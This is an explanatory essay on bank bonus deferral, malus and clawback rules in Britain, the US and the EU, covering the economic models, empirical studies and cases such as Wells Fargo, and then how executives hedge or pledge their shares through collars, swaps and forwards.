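The average wait for the whole bonus, including the part paid at once, falls from three years to about 1.2. Most of the drop comes from the faster schedule. If the regulators had changed only the percentages, the average would be about 2.3 years.

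The regulators hope that banks will respond by moving pay from salaries into bonuses, which would put more of it at risk. But because the wait is now shorter, the bank would have to raise the £1 million bonus to about £2.2 million to keep as much money at risk for as long as before.

Fewer people now face deferral. A bank can exempt a material risk taker whose total pay is no more than £660,000 if variable pay is no more than 33% of it. For example, a bank can pay someone with a £410,000 salary a £190,000 bonus immediately and entirely in cash. Before the change, the limit was £44,000 of variable pay.

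Banks can also apply the new schedule to unvested bonuses from earlier years. A legal minimum stops banks from renegotiating deferral once the work is done, but here the regulators shortened it. Bankers may now expect the rules to loosen again before their pay vests, and so take long deferral less seriously.

### The bad outcomes that take longer than four years

The case for four years rests partly on how long bad decisions take to come to light. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that banks discovered about 70% of bad outcomes within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. This is a good argument against the three-year minimum that one respondent suggested, because banks discovered more than a fifth of bad outcomes in the fourth year alone, and in theory a company should keep waiting while useful evidence is arriving that fast.

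It is a weaker argument for cutting the deferral period from seven years to four. The figures imply that 30% of bad outcomes are still undiscovered after four years, but don't show how many of these appear by year seven. The old rule caught much more than the new one if nearly all of them do, but neither rule catches them if most take ten years.

The data also have limits. They come from large banks' reports on their pay policies for 2018 to 2022, and the regulator, which had to make assumptions to match the records, calls the findings "indicative rather than definitive". The percentages don't weight events by cost, so a minor breach counts as much as a disaster. Some of the most expensive problems have emerged very slowly. British firms faced fines and compensation claims between 2011 and 2017 for mis-selling payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover borrowers' loan repayments.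 That business had been under way at least a decade earlier. Five years of data also can't cover a whole credit cycle, which the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has put at eight to 30 years.

A four-year minimum also protects less than it seems to, because the pay vests gradually. Three years after the award, only £117,000 of the £1 million bonus remains unvested, but more than half of bad outcomes take longer than three years to discover. Banks award bonuses after the end of the year, so the four years start some months after the decision, and the protection is slightly better than this comparison implies.

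For the other 30%, the regulators point first to the freeze on vesting during investigations. The freeze helps when suspicion arises in year three and the investigation lasts until year five, but it can't help if nobody has noticed the problem.

The bank can also cancel unvested bonuses from other years. A senior manager who earns a £1 million bonus every year will have about £1.17 million unvested just after each award, compared with £3 million under the old rules. The bank could cancel that money over a decision made six years earlier. This works for people who stay at the bank, but someone who received their last bonus more than four years ago usually has no unvested bonus left to cancel.

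The remaining tool is clawback, which British banks can use for five to seven years after an award, depending on the person's role. Clawback can recover pay for some problems discovered late, but this is harder than refusing to pay in the first place, which the longer old schedule allowed. The problems with payment protection insurance emerged so slowly that even seven years would often have been too short.

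### The American rule that nobody has finished

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act orders six American agencies to ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion of assets. The agencies have to act jointly, and Congress gave them until April 2011. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes what happened instead:

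- In 2011 the agencies proposed a rule based on general principles.
- In 2016 they proposed specific requirements. The largest institutions would have had to defer at least 60% of senior executives' incentive pay for at least four years, and the next largest 50% for three.
- In 2019 they circulated a new draft among themselves but never published it.
- In 2024 four of them brought back the 2016 text with new questions for the public.

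The Federal Reserve and the SEC didn't join the 2024 attempt. The chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, said the proposal couldn't advance without them (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, wanted to know what problem the rule would solve (Troutman, 2024).

In March 2025 the FDIC, by then under a Republican majority, withdrew the proposal (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC withdraws proposed rules on brokered deposits, corporate governance, executive pay*, 2025). The SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda that year (Dunshee, *Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025). In December the SEC told GAO that it couldn't act alone and had done enough. By March 2026 none of the other five agencies had reported a new joint proposal, although two said they were still willing to work on one.

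Powell's question was reasonable, because large American banks already defer a lot of pay. Regulators issued guidance in 2010 that recommended deferral without setting a minimum. By 2011, the banks the Federal Reserve reviewed were deferring more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay on average, according to its *Incentive compensation practices report* (2011).

The bank failures of 2023 don't settle whether a binding rule would help. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic paid their executives much as similar banks did. Incentives made up a median of 86% of pay at the three, compared with 83% at their peers, and long-term awards generally took three or four years to pay out. The structure of pay can't easily explain why these banks failed and the others survived. But if all the banks used similar schedules, the comparison can't show whether longer deferral would have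 made them safer.

When a bank fails, its shares usually become almost worthless, so malus takes little from executives paid in shares. Clawback could still recover the proceeds of shares they had already sold. Top executives at the three banks disposed of about $214 million of shares between January 2021 and March 2023. At the two banks where executives disposed of shares in the final quarter, the amount was similar to a year earlier, which suggests they didn't rush to sell before the collapse. One of the three banks paid bonuses on the day it failed. American Banker's *GAO* describes a bill backed by senators from both parties that would have required regulators to recover some or all of the pay that executives of a failed bank had received in the previous five years.

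### How banks have used malus and clawback

American banks can cancel and recover pay under their own policies. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The loss came to light within months, and the bank took back about two years' pay from people it held responsible. The board also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for the year, from $23 million to $11.5 million, by awarding him a smaller bonus, which is neither malus nor clawback.

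Wells Fargo acted much more slowly. Its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened large numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in December 2013, but the board didn't take back any of chief executive John Stumpf's pay until September 2016, when it cancelled about $41 million of his unvested shares after the authorities had imposed $185 million in penalties. In April 2017, after an investigation by the independent directors, it clawed back about $28 million he had already received. The scandal didn't lead to a restatement, so a clawback that required one, as Rule 10D-1 does, would have recovered nothing.

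The delay at Wells Fargo shows why knowing how long problems take to discover isn't enough to choose the right deferral period. Staff or journalists may know about a problem years before the board is willing to act on it, and pay keeps vesting in the meantime.

British banks have rarely applied malus to senior managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's staff found that no senior manager lost any pay in 80% of the cases in which a bank used malus against some employees. Some of those cases may have involved misconduct that no manager could reasonably have prevented. But the regulator already expected banks to look beyond the people directly at fault, and it found little evidence that they consistently did.

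Since October 2025, British banks have had to consider cutting the pay of managers who were responsible for the area where something went wrong. Some respondents to the consultation asked the regulators to define when a cut would be reasonable, but the regulators refused, to leave banks flexibility. A remuneration committee can therefore consider cutting the chief executive's bonus, decide against it and still comply with the rule.

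## Whether the bank rules reduced risk-taking

Regulators wanted the bonus rules to make banks safer. Their argument has three steps:

1. Before 2008, banks paid large bonuses soon after the trades and loans that earned them.
2. Bankers therefore took risks that made money quickly but could cause large losses years later.
3. If bankers have to wait for their bonuses, and can lose them in the meantime, they will avoid such risks.

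In 2014 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said that pay schemes had "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future". Economists disagree about the second step, that such pay caused the risk-taking. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), cited in Cerasi, Deininger and colleagues' *How Post-crisis Regulation Has Affected Bank CEO Compensation* (2018), argue that high pay before the crisis reflected the greater risk of the job and did not cause that risk. The third step has a different weakness, since bankers don't write their own contracts.

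### Shareholders can rewrite the rest of the contract

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, note that shareholders decide, through the board, how much care to pay the manager to take. Bank shareholders want less care than society does, because others bear part of the loss if the bank fails. A rule that delays bonuses doesn't change what shareholders want, and they can adjust the salary and the size of the bonus until the manager is as careless as before. This is an example of the Lucas critique, which holds that a forecast of a policy's effects is unreliable if it assumes that people will not adapt to the policy.

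As in the researchers' earlier model of the best payment date, the manager chooses once how much care to take, and waiting to pay brings better evidence but costs money. Here the only evidence is whether the bank survives. The regulator bans bonuses before a certain date but does not restrict salaries.

Such a ban can only raise the cost of getting a given level of care from the manager. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the increase as a tax. Shareholders have a reason to pay for better care if the tax falls mainly on poor care, but they will accept less care if it falls mainly on good care.

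Suppose a manager has a good outside offer and will accept only a package worth $1 million. Cutting the bank's yearly risk of failure by one percentage point makes the bank about 3% more likely to survive for three years. If a $1 million bonus depends on the bank surviving that long, the cut makes the bonus worth about $30,000 more, so the manager will accept up to $30,000 worth of trouble to achieve it, which we can call ordinary care. If the bonus comes after four years, the manager will accept up to $40,000 worth of trouble, which we can call better care.

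Now the regulator bans bonuses before year four. A bank that wants only ordinary care can offer a $750,000 bonus after four years and pay the other $250,000 as salary. The bonus again makes the percentage point worth $30,000. The table shows what the bank pays if the manager's annual discount rate is 10 percentage points higher than the shareholders'. It excludes the small amount the manager would want for the extra effort.

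| Earliest date for a bonus | Cost of ordinary care | Cost of better care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1,350,000 | $1,492,000 | $142,000 |
| 4 years | $1,369,000 | $1,492,000 | $123,000 |
| 7 years | $1,434,000 | $1,579,000 | $145,000 |
| 10 years | $1,515,000 | $1,687,000 | $172,000 |

The four-year rule makes ordinary care more expensive but leaves the cost of better care unchanged, so some banks will switch to better care. The ten-year rule raises the cost of both, but raises the cost of better care more, because better care requires a larger bonus and all of it must now be deferred for ten years. Shareholders will then pay for less care than they would with no rule. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that a long enough delay always has this effect, though how long it must be depends on the numbers used.

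Even a short required delay may fail to increase care if the manager's outside offers are poor. In that case, the bank can get more care by paying the bonus later or by making it larger. If it would have chosen a larger bonus, even a short delay makes better care more expensive. The effect of the rule therefore depends on when carelessness raises the risk of failure. In one family of examples, a slightly longer delay increases care if the effect of carelessness on that risk grows over time, and reduces care if the effect fades.

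In this model, moderate deferral works reliably only when banks have to compete hard for staff. That same competition was behind British banks' complaint that long deferral made it harder to recruit.

### Why clawback on bonuses adds nothing in the model

Hoffmann and colleagues model clawback as malus, meaning the manager loses the bonus if the bank fails before the deferral period ends. Requiring malus changes nothing in the model, because a bank that has to wait until year four to pay the bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving until then, which gives the manager a stronger reason to take care at no extra cost.

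In the example, a bank that wants only ordinary care responds to the four-year rule by paying $250,000 as salary, which the manager keeps even if the bank fails. British regulators have considered extending clawback to salaries. The whole $1 million would then depend on the bank's survival, and the manager would take better care whether or not shareholders wanted it. Hoffmann and colleagues assume a manager who is indifferent to risk, but real managers dislike risk and need money to live on, so they would demand much more pay in return for putting their salaries at risk.

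Banks can also change how the bonus grows with results. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) describes a model by Thanassoulis and Tanaka in which a bank gets round a clawback rule by making the bonus rise more than proportionally with shareholders' returns. A banker whose bonus quadruples when returns double may still gamble despite the risk of losing everything.

The claim that clawback adds nothing holds only if boards already cancel bonuses when they should. British banks have rarely cut senior managers' bonuses after something went wrong, so a clawback requirement could have more effect in practice than in the model, if it left boards less room to do nothing. The model also leaves out misconduct discovered while the bank is healthy, as at Wells Fargo, because the only bad news in it is the bank's failure.

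Von Thadden (2019), in *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements*, raised two other objections to an early draft. First, the manager in the model chooses how hard to work to keep the bank from failing, whereas regulators worry about how much risk bankers take. Second, the best payment date depends on the manager's impatience, which only the manager knows. Hoffmann and colleagues reply to the first objection that a rule would still tax some combinations of effort and risk more than others. The second is harder to answer, and it is a bigger problem for regulators than for the model. The British rules covered 1,641 people at Barclays alone in 2017, and no regulator could know how impatient each of them was.

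### Pay rules and capital requirements

A capital requirement sets how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders. Shareholders with more of their own money at stake lose more if the bank fails, so they want managers to take more care. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore see capital requirements as treating the cause of excessive risk, and pay rules as treating a symptom. In their summary of the paper, they advise using pay rules only if regulators cannot raise capital requirements far enough.

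Feess and Wohlschlegel (2018), in *Bank capital requirements and mandatory deferral of compensation*, are more favorable to deferral. They ignore the conflict between managers and shareholders and ask who bears the cost of the manager's pay when a bank fails. Suppose a manager wants $1 million on average, and a risky project has an even chance of bankrupting the bank. If the bank pays the $1 million at the start, shareholders bear the cost only when the project succeeds, or $500,000 on average. When it fails, creditors or taxpayers lose the $1 million already paid to the manager.

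If the bank may pay only while it is solvent, the manager will want $2 million after a success to make up for getting nothing after a failure. Shareholders then bear the full average cost of $1 million. With a safe project, they pay $1 million under either arrangement. Deferral therefore makes the risky project $500,000 less attractive to them without changing anyone's effort or foresight.

This effect matters only if pay is substantial compared with shareholders' equity. Feess and Wohlschlegel report that pay at banks often exceeds 30% of equity and sometimes exceeds 80%.

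In one model, regulators who require deferral can set lower capital requirements without making banks more likely to fail, so banks can finance more projects. This works well when there are plenty of safe projects. When safe projects are scarce, deferral can leave more of the risky ones to a less capable bank. This happens if the bank that is better at managing risk can also tell which projects are safe, because deferral leads it to take those. Allowing early pay may then be better.

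The two models give different results partly because Feess and Wohlschlegel don't let shareholders respond with larger bonuses. How much shareholders interfere in practice probably varies from bank to bank. Kolm, Laux and Lóránth (2017), in *Bank Regulation, CEO Compensation, and Boards*, find that pay rules are very effective when the board leaves decisions about risk to the chief executive, but an active board can overrule a cautious chief executive.

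### How people respond when nobody can change the contract

Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether people take fewer risks when they could lose a bonus, because the experimenter sets the pay and shareholders cannot change it.

In a Bank of England working paper from 2020, Harris, Tanaka and Soane asked 253 participants to invest on behalf of an imaginary bank. Some earned a bonus in proportion to their returns, while others faced a bonus cap or malus. When the bonus depended only on their own results, participants with a cap or malus took less risk. When they had to beat their peers to earn a bonus, everyone took more risk and the restrictions had a much weaker effect. Participants took less risk when they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

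Banks that rank their traders against each other may therefore undo much of what malus achieves. The result for teams suggests that cutting unvested pay when a line of business does badly, as the international standard sets out, could make staff more cautious.

Penalties don't always make people more careful. In *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, 153 students took more risk under a scheme with widely varying bonuses, including negative ones. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) warn in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* that a bonus cap may reduce the effort bankers put into finding good projects, which could make banks riskier.

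These experiments can't show whether a four- or seven-year wait reduces risk-taking. The participants in the 2020 experiment were university students, according to the journalist Huw Jones, and a laboratory session can't reproduce years of waiting for a large part of one's income.

### What British banks did when the wait became longer

In 2016 Britain raised the minimum deferral period from three years to five or seven for some senior staff and left it unchanged for others at the same banks. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) tests whether banks rewrite contracts in response by comparing how pay changed for the two groups between 2014 and 2017. It uses data on individual staff at five large banks.

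Total pay rose about 3% more for the staff who had to wait longer. For these staff, banks also cut the part of the bonus that they deferred voluntarily, beyond the legal minimum, from 4.7% of the bonus in 2015 to 2.2% in 2016. For other staff, it fell from 4.5% to 3.5%. So banks partly offset the rule, though the voluntary part was small to begin with.

The extra pay was more than staff would need to compensate them for the delay alone at a discount rate of 4%. Sakalauskaite and Harris calculate that, at that rate, the longer wait cost staff at most about 1.75% of their bonuses, or less than 1% of total pay. Staff may have discounted the future more heavily, or wanted compensation for the added risk of losing the money.

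Other explanations are possible. The affected staff were more senior, and some may have been due a promotion. A new regime in the same year also made the most senior managers personally accountable for their areas, and they may have wanted more pay for that. But pay also rose more for staff outside that regime who moved to a five-year wait. The result is weaker in one of the closest comparisons. Among staff who all had a three-year wait in 2014, pay rose only about 1% more for those who moved to five years than for those who stayed at three, and that difference could easily be chance.

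Hoffmann and colleagues' model predicts that a bank required to defer bonuses for a very long time will shift pay from bonuses to salaries, and they suggest that regulators treat such a shift as a sign that the delay is too long. The British evidence is mixed. Fixed pay rose 1.5% to 2% more for the affected staff, but bonuses kept pace, so the ratio of bonus to fixed pay fell no more for them than for others. This is a reason to doubt that five years was too long for most of them. The evidence is weaker for seven years, because only 74 people in the 2016 data had to wait that long.

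The pay rises also suggest that these bankers had good enough outside offers to insist on compensation. The model predicts that moderate deferral makes managers more careful in that case, but Sakalauskaite and Harris could not measure whether these bankers became more careful.

### Risk at British banks after 2010

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, come closest to measuring how the pay rules affected risk itself. They study Britain's 2010 Remuneration Code, which was meant to lengthen bank executives' horizons and curb their risk-taking. They measure both how much a company adds to systemic risk, the danger facing the whole financial system, and how exposed it is to that risk. Both measures rose after 2010 at British banks and at other British companies, but they rose less at the banks.

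This is what regulators hoped for. An earlier draft, *Regulation of Executive Compensation* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2016), also found that British banks deferred more of their bonuses after the Code, so the rule did change pay. Investors reacted well to the Code at first but badly to the later bonus cap.

But banks differed from other companies in more than their pay rules. After the crisis, regulators around the world made banks hold more capital. The European directive of 2013, for instance, raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. More capital would make banks safer even if bonuses stayed the same. Banks had also just been through the worst crisis in decades, so their risk may have had less room to rise. Comparing banks with supermarkets or manufacturers can't remove either problem.

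The Code also made it harder for British banks to keep their chief executives. More of them left without being forced out than at other British companies. This could have made the banks safer if the reckless ones left, or less safe if the cautious ones did.

### Whether chief executives' pay now depends more on risk

Cerasi and colleagues compare banks in countries that adopted the Financial Stability Board's standards with banks in countries that did not, using 173 large banks in 36 countries from 2006 to 2014. About three quarters of the banks were in countries that adopted the standards or in the European Union. They treat 2011 as the year the standards took effect, and study the share of a chief executive's pay that is variable and how closely it follows the bank's profits and the volatility of its shares.

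Pay became less sensitive to short-term profit at commercial banks subject to the standards. Before the standards, a return on equity 10 percentage points higher in two consecutive years was associated with a variable share of pay about 6.7 points higher. Afterwards, the difference was about 3.7 points. But the link seems to have weakened even more at commercial banks outside the standards, although that estimate is much less precise. Cerasi and colleagues suggest that those banks copied the others, but it is just as possible that something else changed pay everywhere.

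The result for risk is more convincing. After 2011, the variable share of chief executives' pay fell at banks with volatile stock prices, relative to banks with steadier ones. The drop appeared at banks subject to the standards, most clearly at investment banks, but was not detectable at banks outside them. It was also clearer at banks that had no chief risk officer before the standards, where one would expect new rules to matter most. The researchers found no similar change when they used 2008 as a false start date for the standards, and the results held when they accounted for how strict each country's capital rules were.

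The standards therefore probably made pay depend more on risk. The study doesn't test whether chief executives then took less risk. A board that cuts the bonus after a turbulent year may only be reacting to bad results, and the chief executive may not have expected the cut when choosing the risks.

### The bonus cap is a different rule

The European Union's bonus cap makes the effect of deferral harder to judge, because the cap began in 2014 under the same directive that raised capital requirements. A cap limits how much a banker can gain from a successful gamble, while deferral and malus mean the banker can lose that gain later. The cap can also work against deferral and malus, and they against it.

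Suppose a banker earns €1 million in fixed pay and a €3 million bonus, which exceeds the cap of 200% of fixed pay. The bank can keep the total at €4 million by raising fixed pay to €1.33 million and cutting the bonus to €2.67 million. If it defers 60% of the bonus, the amount it could cancel falls from €1.8 million to €1.6 million.

Banks do seem to respond this way. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) covers 130 board members at 45 of Europe's most important banks, in the three years before and the three years after the decision to introduce the cap, and compares executives whose pay exceeded the new limit with those whose pay did not. Banks made up for the cap with higher fixed pay. The researchers found no fall in risk-taking, though they call this evidence "only suggestive". More executives left, but the increase came from chief executives of poorly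 performing banks.

Koetter, in *Study on Europe's top bankers*, goes further by calling for the cap's abolition, arguing that pay that doesn't depend on results works like insurance and can tempt even cautious bankers to take more risk. That may be true, but the published paper doesn't support such a firm conclusion.

Sakalauskaite and Harris found the same switch at six British banks between 2014 and 2019. When a banker's bonus came close to the limit of 200% of fixed pay, fixed pay grew about 5% faster the following year than it did for similar colleagues, while total pay grew at about the same rate. Most of the increase came from allowances tied to the banker's role rather than from salary. Only about 4% of the bankers with bonuses were this close to the limit, so the effect on the banks' costs was probably small.

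A cap on the ratio of bonus to fixed pay directly rewards banks for switching from bonuses to fixed pay, because each extra euro of fixed pay allows up to two more euros of bonus. Deferral gives banks a weaker reason to switch, and British banks didn't clearly do so in 2016. Even so, findings about the cap are sometimes used as evidence against deferral. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, cite Colonnello and colleagues to show that banks make this switch when rules restrict bonuses.

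The laboratory results on caps don't apply to the European rule either. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka point out that the cap in the 2020 experiment limited total pay as well as the bonus. The European cap limits only the ratio of bonus to fixed pay, so a bank can raise both together.

Britain created a cleaner test by abolishing its bonus cap in October 2023 while leaving its deferral rules alone for another two years. Yerramilli (2025) uses the change to study the pay of all material risk takers, and finds that the banks' bonus culture had survived the cap. Yerramilli also argues that other changes at the time confound the studies of the 2010 Code and the 2014 cap. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) goes further, arguing that there is no empirical evidence that restricting pay is either necessary or sufficient to curb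 bank risk. That seems right about the cap but a little too harsh on deferral and malus, since Kleymenova and Tuna have some evidence for them, though capital rules could explain their results.

### Predictions that nobody has tested

Researchers have tested whether people take less risk when they can lose a bonus, whether longer deferral makes bankers more expensive, and whether chief executives' pay now depends more on risk. They have not isolated the effect of a longer deferral period on the risks that banks take. Sakalauskaite and Harris say this is hard because other safety rules changed at the same time, there is no good comparison group, and the benefits may take many years to appear.

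The main prediction of Hoffmann and colleagues is also untested. They predict that a moderate delay makes traders who could easily move to a hedge fund more careful, but could make executives with few other options either more or less careful. A researcher could test this by comparing how often the two groups broke their banks' risk limits before and after 2016. A bank's total losses would be a poor measure because they depend on many people and on luck.

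The prediction that very long deferral makes managers less careful will be harder to test, because few people ever had to wait seven years and bank failures are rare. The model also predicts that extending clawback to salaries would work best, but the British and European rules do not do this. Researchers could test Feess and Wohlschlegel's warning by using loan data to check whether risky borrowers moved from well-run banks to weaker ones after deferral became compulsory.

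In October 2025 Britain cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers by three years, to four, which offers another chance to study how deferral affects pay. If the extra 3% was compensation for waiting, it should shrink for these managers compared with staff whose wait hardly changed. That could be visible within a year or two. Any effect on risk will take longer to appear, because many bad decisions come to light only years later.

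## Hedging and pledging of shares by executives

Every deferral scheme depends on executives still losing money if later results are bad. An executive can hedge against that loss by signing a private contract with an investment bank that pays out if the share price falls. Like a buy-out that replaces a forfeited award, the contract removes the loss but leaves the terms of the deferral intact. An executive who pledges shares borrows money against them, and so can spend the money early but still loses if the share price falls.

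### Collars, swaps, forwards and exchange funds

In a zero-cost collar, the executive buys a put option, which is the right to sell shares at a fixed price, and sells the bank a call option, which is the right to buy the shares at a higher fixed price. The money from the call covers the price of the put, so the executive pays nothing upfront.

Suppose an executive owns 100,000 shares priced at $50, buys puts on them with a strike price of $45, and sells calls on them with a strike price of $56. If the share price falls to $30, the shares lose $2 million in value. But the puts let the executive sell them at $45, so the loss is $0.5 million.

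| Share price when the collar ends | Gain or loss without the collar | Gain or loss with the collar |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | −$2.0 million | −$0.5 million |
| $40 | −$1.0 million | −$0.5 million |
| $50 | 0 | 0 |
| $60 | +$1.0 million | +$0.6 million |
| $70 | +$2.0 million | +$0.6 million |

Between $45 and $56, the executive gains or loses as much as before. Below $45, further damage to the company costs them nothing. Deferral is meant to make executives worry about disasters that take years to appear, but a collar shields them from much of the loss. It also removes any reward for long-term success that lifts the share price above $56.

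Real collars usually leave executives more of the gains than the one in the example. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2009), in *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments*, found that the median put had a strike price 10% below the share price, as in the example, but the median call had a strike price 41% above it. The median collar lasted about three years, as long as a typical vesting period.

In an equity swap, the executive gives the bank the return on the shares and receives the return on something else, so the executive no longer gains or loses when the share price moves. In 1994 Lorne Weil, chief executive of the betting-equipment company Autotote, swapped the return on 500,000 shares, worth $13.4 million, for interest payments. Autotote's share price then fell by 20%. Swaps became less popular after 1997, when American tax law began to treat them as sales.

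A prepaid variable forward combines a hedge with a cash advance, usually 80% to 90% of the shares' value. In return, the executive promises to deliver shares later, with the number depending on the price at that time. Suppose an executive with 100,000 shares at $50 receives $4.25 million under a contract with a floor of $50. If the price is $30 when the contract ends, the executive hands over all the shares and keeps the $4.25 million. If the price is $60, the executive hands over $5 million worth, or about 83,300 shares, and keeps the rest. Above an agreed ceiling, the bank takes part of any further gain.

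Maurice Greenberg used a forward contract to hedge 4.42 million shares of the insurer AIG in 2005, the year he stepped down as its chief executive. The shares were then worth about $67 each, and had fallen to $1.97 when he settled the contract in 2008, during the financial crisis. Bettis and colleagues calculate that he made more than $230 million from the contract.

In an exchange fund, executives and large shareholders from many companies put their shares into a partnership, and each gets a stake in the whole portfolio. They typically have to leave their shares there for up to seven years. Setting up a fund can take months, so exchange funds are poorly suited to trading on news that is about to become public.

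Executives could diversify by selling vested shares, but hedging often lets them postpone the tax and keep the votes. Hedged shares also still appear as theirs in the proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before a vote. An investor who reads that the chief executive owns $5 million of stock may overestimate how much they would lose if the company did badly.

### Hedging shares that have not vested

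Executives usually can't use unvested shares in these contracts, because they don't own them yet. But they can offset the risk using their other holdings. Suppose an executive has 60,000 vested and 40,000 unvested shares, so each $1 fall in the share price costs the executive $100,000. A swap on the vested shares reduces that cost to $40,000 without involving the unvested ones. If the bank accepts the vested shares as security for a swap on 100,000 shares, the cost falls to zero.

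The larger swap is risky because the executive may lose the unvested shares by resigning or through malus. If the share price then rises by $10, the executive owes the bank $400,000 on shares they no longer have, while a $10 fall earns them $400,000. Forfeiture and malus therefore discourage executives from hedging unvested pay, even where hedging is allowed.

Executives can also bet against something that tends to move with their company's shares. Suppose an oil company's shares usually fall by 8% when the oil price falls by 10%. A chief executive with $5 million of unvested shares can offset the effect of oil prices with a $4 million bet against oil. If the oil price falls by 10%, the shares lose $400,000 and the bet gains $400,000. A ban on trading options in the company's own shares wouldn't prevent this.

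Such a bet doesn't necessarily weaken the executive's incentives, since it removes luck and leaves them exposed to their own mistakes. But it may change which projects they choose. *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value* (Acharya and Bisin, 2009) studies managers who can hedge against the whole market but not against risks specific to their company. These managers pass up company-specific projects in favour of standard ones that carry more market risk. The oil executive might choose another oil field over an unproven technology, because only the oil field's risk is easy to hedge.

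Shareholders could inspect executives' personal investments, but inspections are expensive. *Managerial Hedging and Portfolio Monitoring* models shareholders who can seize the gains from any hedge they find. The best contract in the model has them inspect only after the company has performed poorly, since that is when a hedge pays out.

### How well insiders timed their hedges

In *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars*, Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001) found that hedges generally involved high-ranking insiders and reduced their effective ownership by about 25% on average. Their sample included 85 collars from 1996 to 1998, and they found no significant abnormal fall in share prices after the collars.

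Later studies with more data suggest that some insiders hedge because they expect bad news. In *An Analysis of Insiders' Use of Prepaid Variable Forward Transactions*, Jagolinzer, Matsunaga and Yeung (2007) examined 203 forwards at 100 companies. The average forward covered 30% of the insider's wealth in the company, or $22 million, far more than a typical share sale. Insiders signed these contracts after their companies had performed well, and earnings and share returns then worsened. According to Bettis and colleagues, however, returns after the forwards were significantly negative only against an index that gives small companies as much weight as large ones.

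The 2009 draft by Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy covers 2,010 hedges by 1,181 insiders at 911 companies between 1996 and 2006. The returns in the table are relative to companies of similar size in the same industry.

| Instrument | Average part of the holding hedged | Return in the year before | Return in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-cost collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid variable forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
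| Equity swap | 33% | +25% | Some evidence of a fall |
| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

Insiders may hedge after a large price rise simply because more of their wealth is then in one company. That explains the returns before the hedge, but not why prices fell after collars and kept rising after exchange funds. Companies were also more likely to restate their earnings or face shareholder lawsuits after their insiders used collars or forwards. If a restatement follows, the company can use Rule 10D-1 to recover incentive pay, but not the gain on a private hedge.

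The share price ended below the put's exercise price in 58% of the collars. Only 31% of companies with similar size and market-to-book ratios would have ended below the same level, so the falls probably don't just reflect the end of the technology boom, even though many of the hedges date from around 2000. The shortfall after collars shrinks from 22% to 8% when the comparison is with companies where insiders openly sold large amounts of stock, which suggests that insiders can time ordinary sales well too.

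The published version of this research, *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2015), concludes that insiders seem to time collars and forwards strategically but use exchange funds mainly to diversify. The evidence covers insiders in general, including directors and outside shareholders with more than 10% of a company. It doesn't show whether executives ran their companies worse after hedging.

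Hedges were hard for shareholders to find because insiders mostly reported them in footnotes. Jagolinzer and colleagues found 74 forwards from 1996 to 2002 by searching electronic filings for keywords. Bettis and colleagues found 444, using data from people who also read the paper filings. Hedging seems to have grown after the period these studies covered. Dye (2016), in *Hedging Executive Compensation Risk*, cites a press report that 107 companies disclosed hedging by executives in 2009, up from 48 in 2007.

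### What boards do when hedging is cheap

A board that expects an executive to hedge can grant more shares. To leave the executive exposed to 100,000 shares after they hedge 30% of the grant, it has to grant about 143,000. *Optimal compensation contracts when managers can hedge* (Gao, 2010) finds that chief executives' wealth does depend more on performance where hedging is cheaper for them.

Gao also finds that shareholders respond by tying the chief executive's wealth more closely to the volatility of the shares and by having the company borrow more. Both could encourage an executive who has hedged some risk to take more risk, though more borrowing also makes the company more fragile.

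Larger grants can offset hedging only if hedging becomes more expensive as the executive does more of it. If an executive can hedge any number of shares for free, the board can't restore the incentive by granting more shares. A ban or a tax on hedging can therefore be useful even if it doesn't stop hedging completely.

Hedging can also help shareholders, because a partly hedged executive is less likely to reject risky but worthwhile projects. Boards might therefore allow some hedging. But it would be safer for the board to choose the hedge, for example by basing pay on how the company's shares perform relative to others in its industry, than to let the executive choose its size and timing.

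### Borrowing against shares

Executives who pledge shares use them as collateral for a personal loan. They keep the voting rights. They also keep nearly all the exposure to the share price if they must repay the loan in full even when the shares are worth less than the debt.

Suppose an executive borrows $2 million against 100,000 shares priced at $50, and the lender requires the shares to be worth at least twice the loan. If the price falls below $40, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for repayment or more security. At $30, the shares are worth $3 million, so the executive has to repay $500,000 or pledge something else. If the executive can't, the lender has to sell a third of the shares for $1 million and use the money to reduce the loan to $1 million. The executive has lost $2 million on the shares, just as they would have without the loan.

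Some loans are non-recourse, meaning the lender can take the shares but nothing else. If the price in this example fell to $10, the executive could give up shares worth $1 million and keep the $2 million. A non-recourse loan therefore works partly like a put option.

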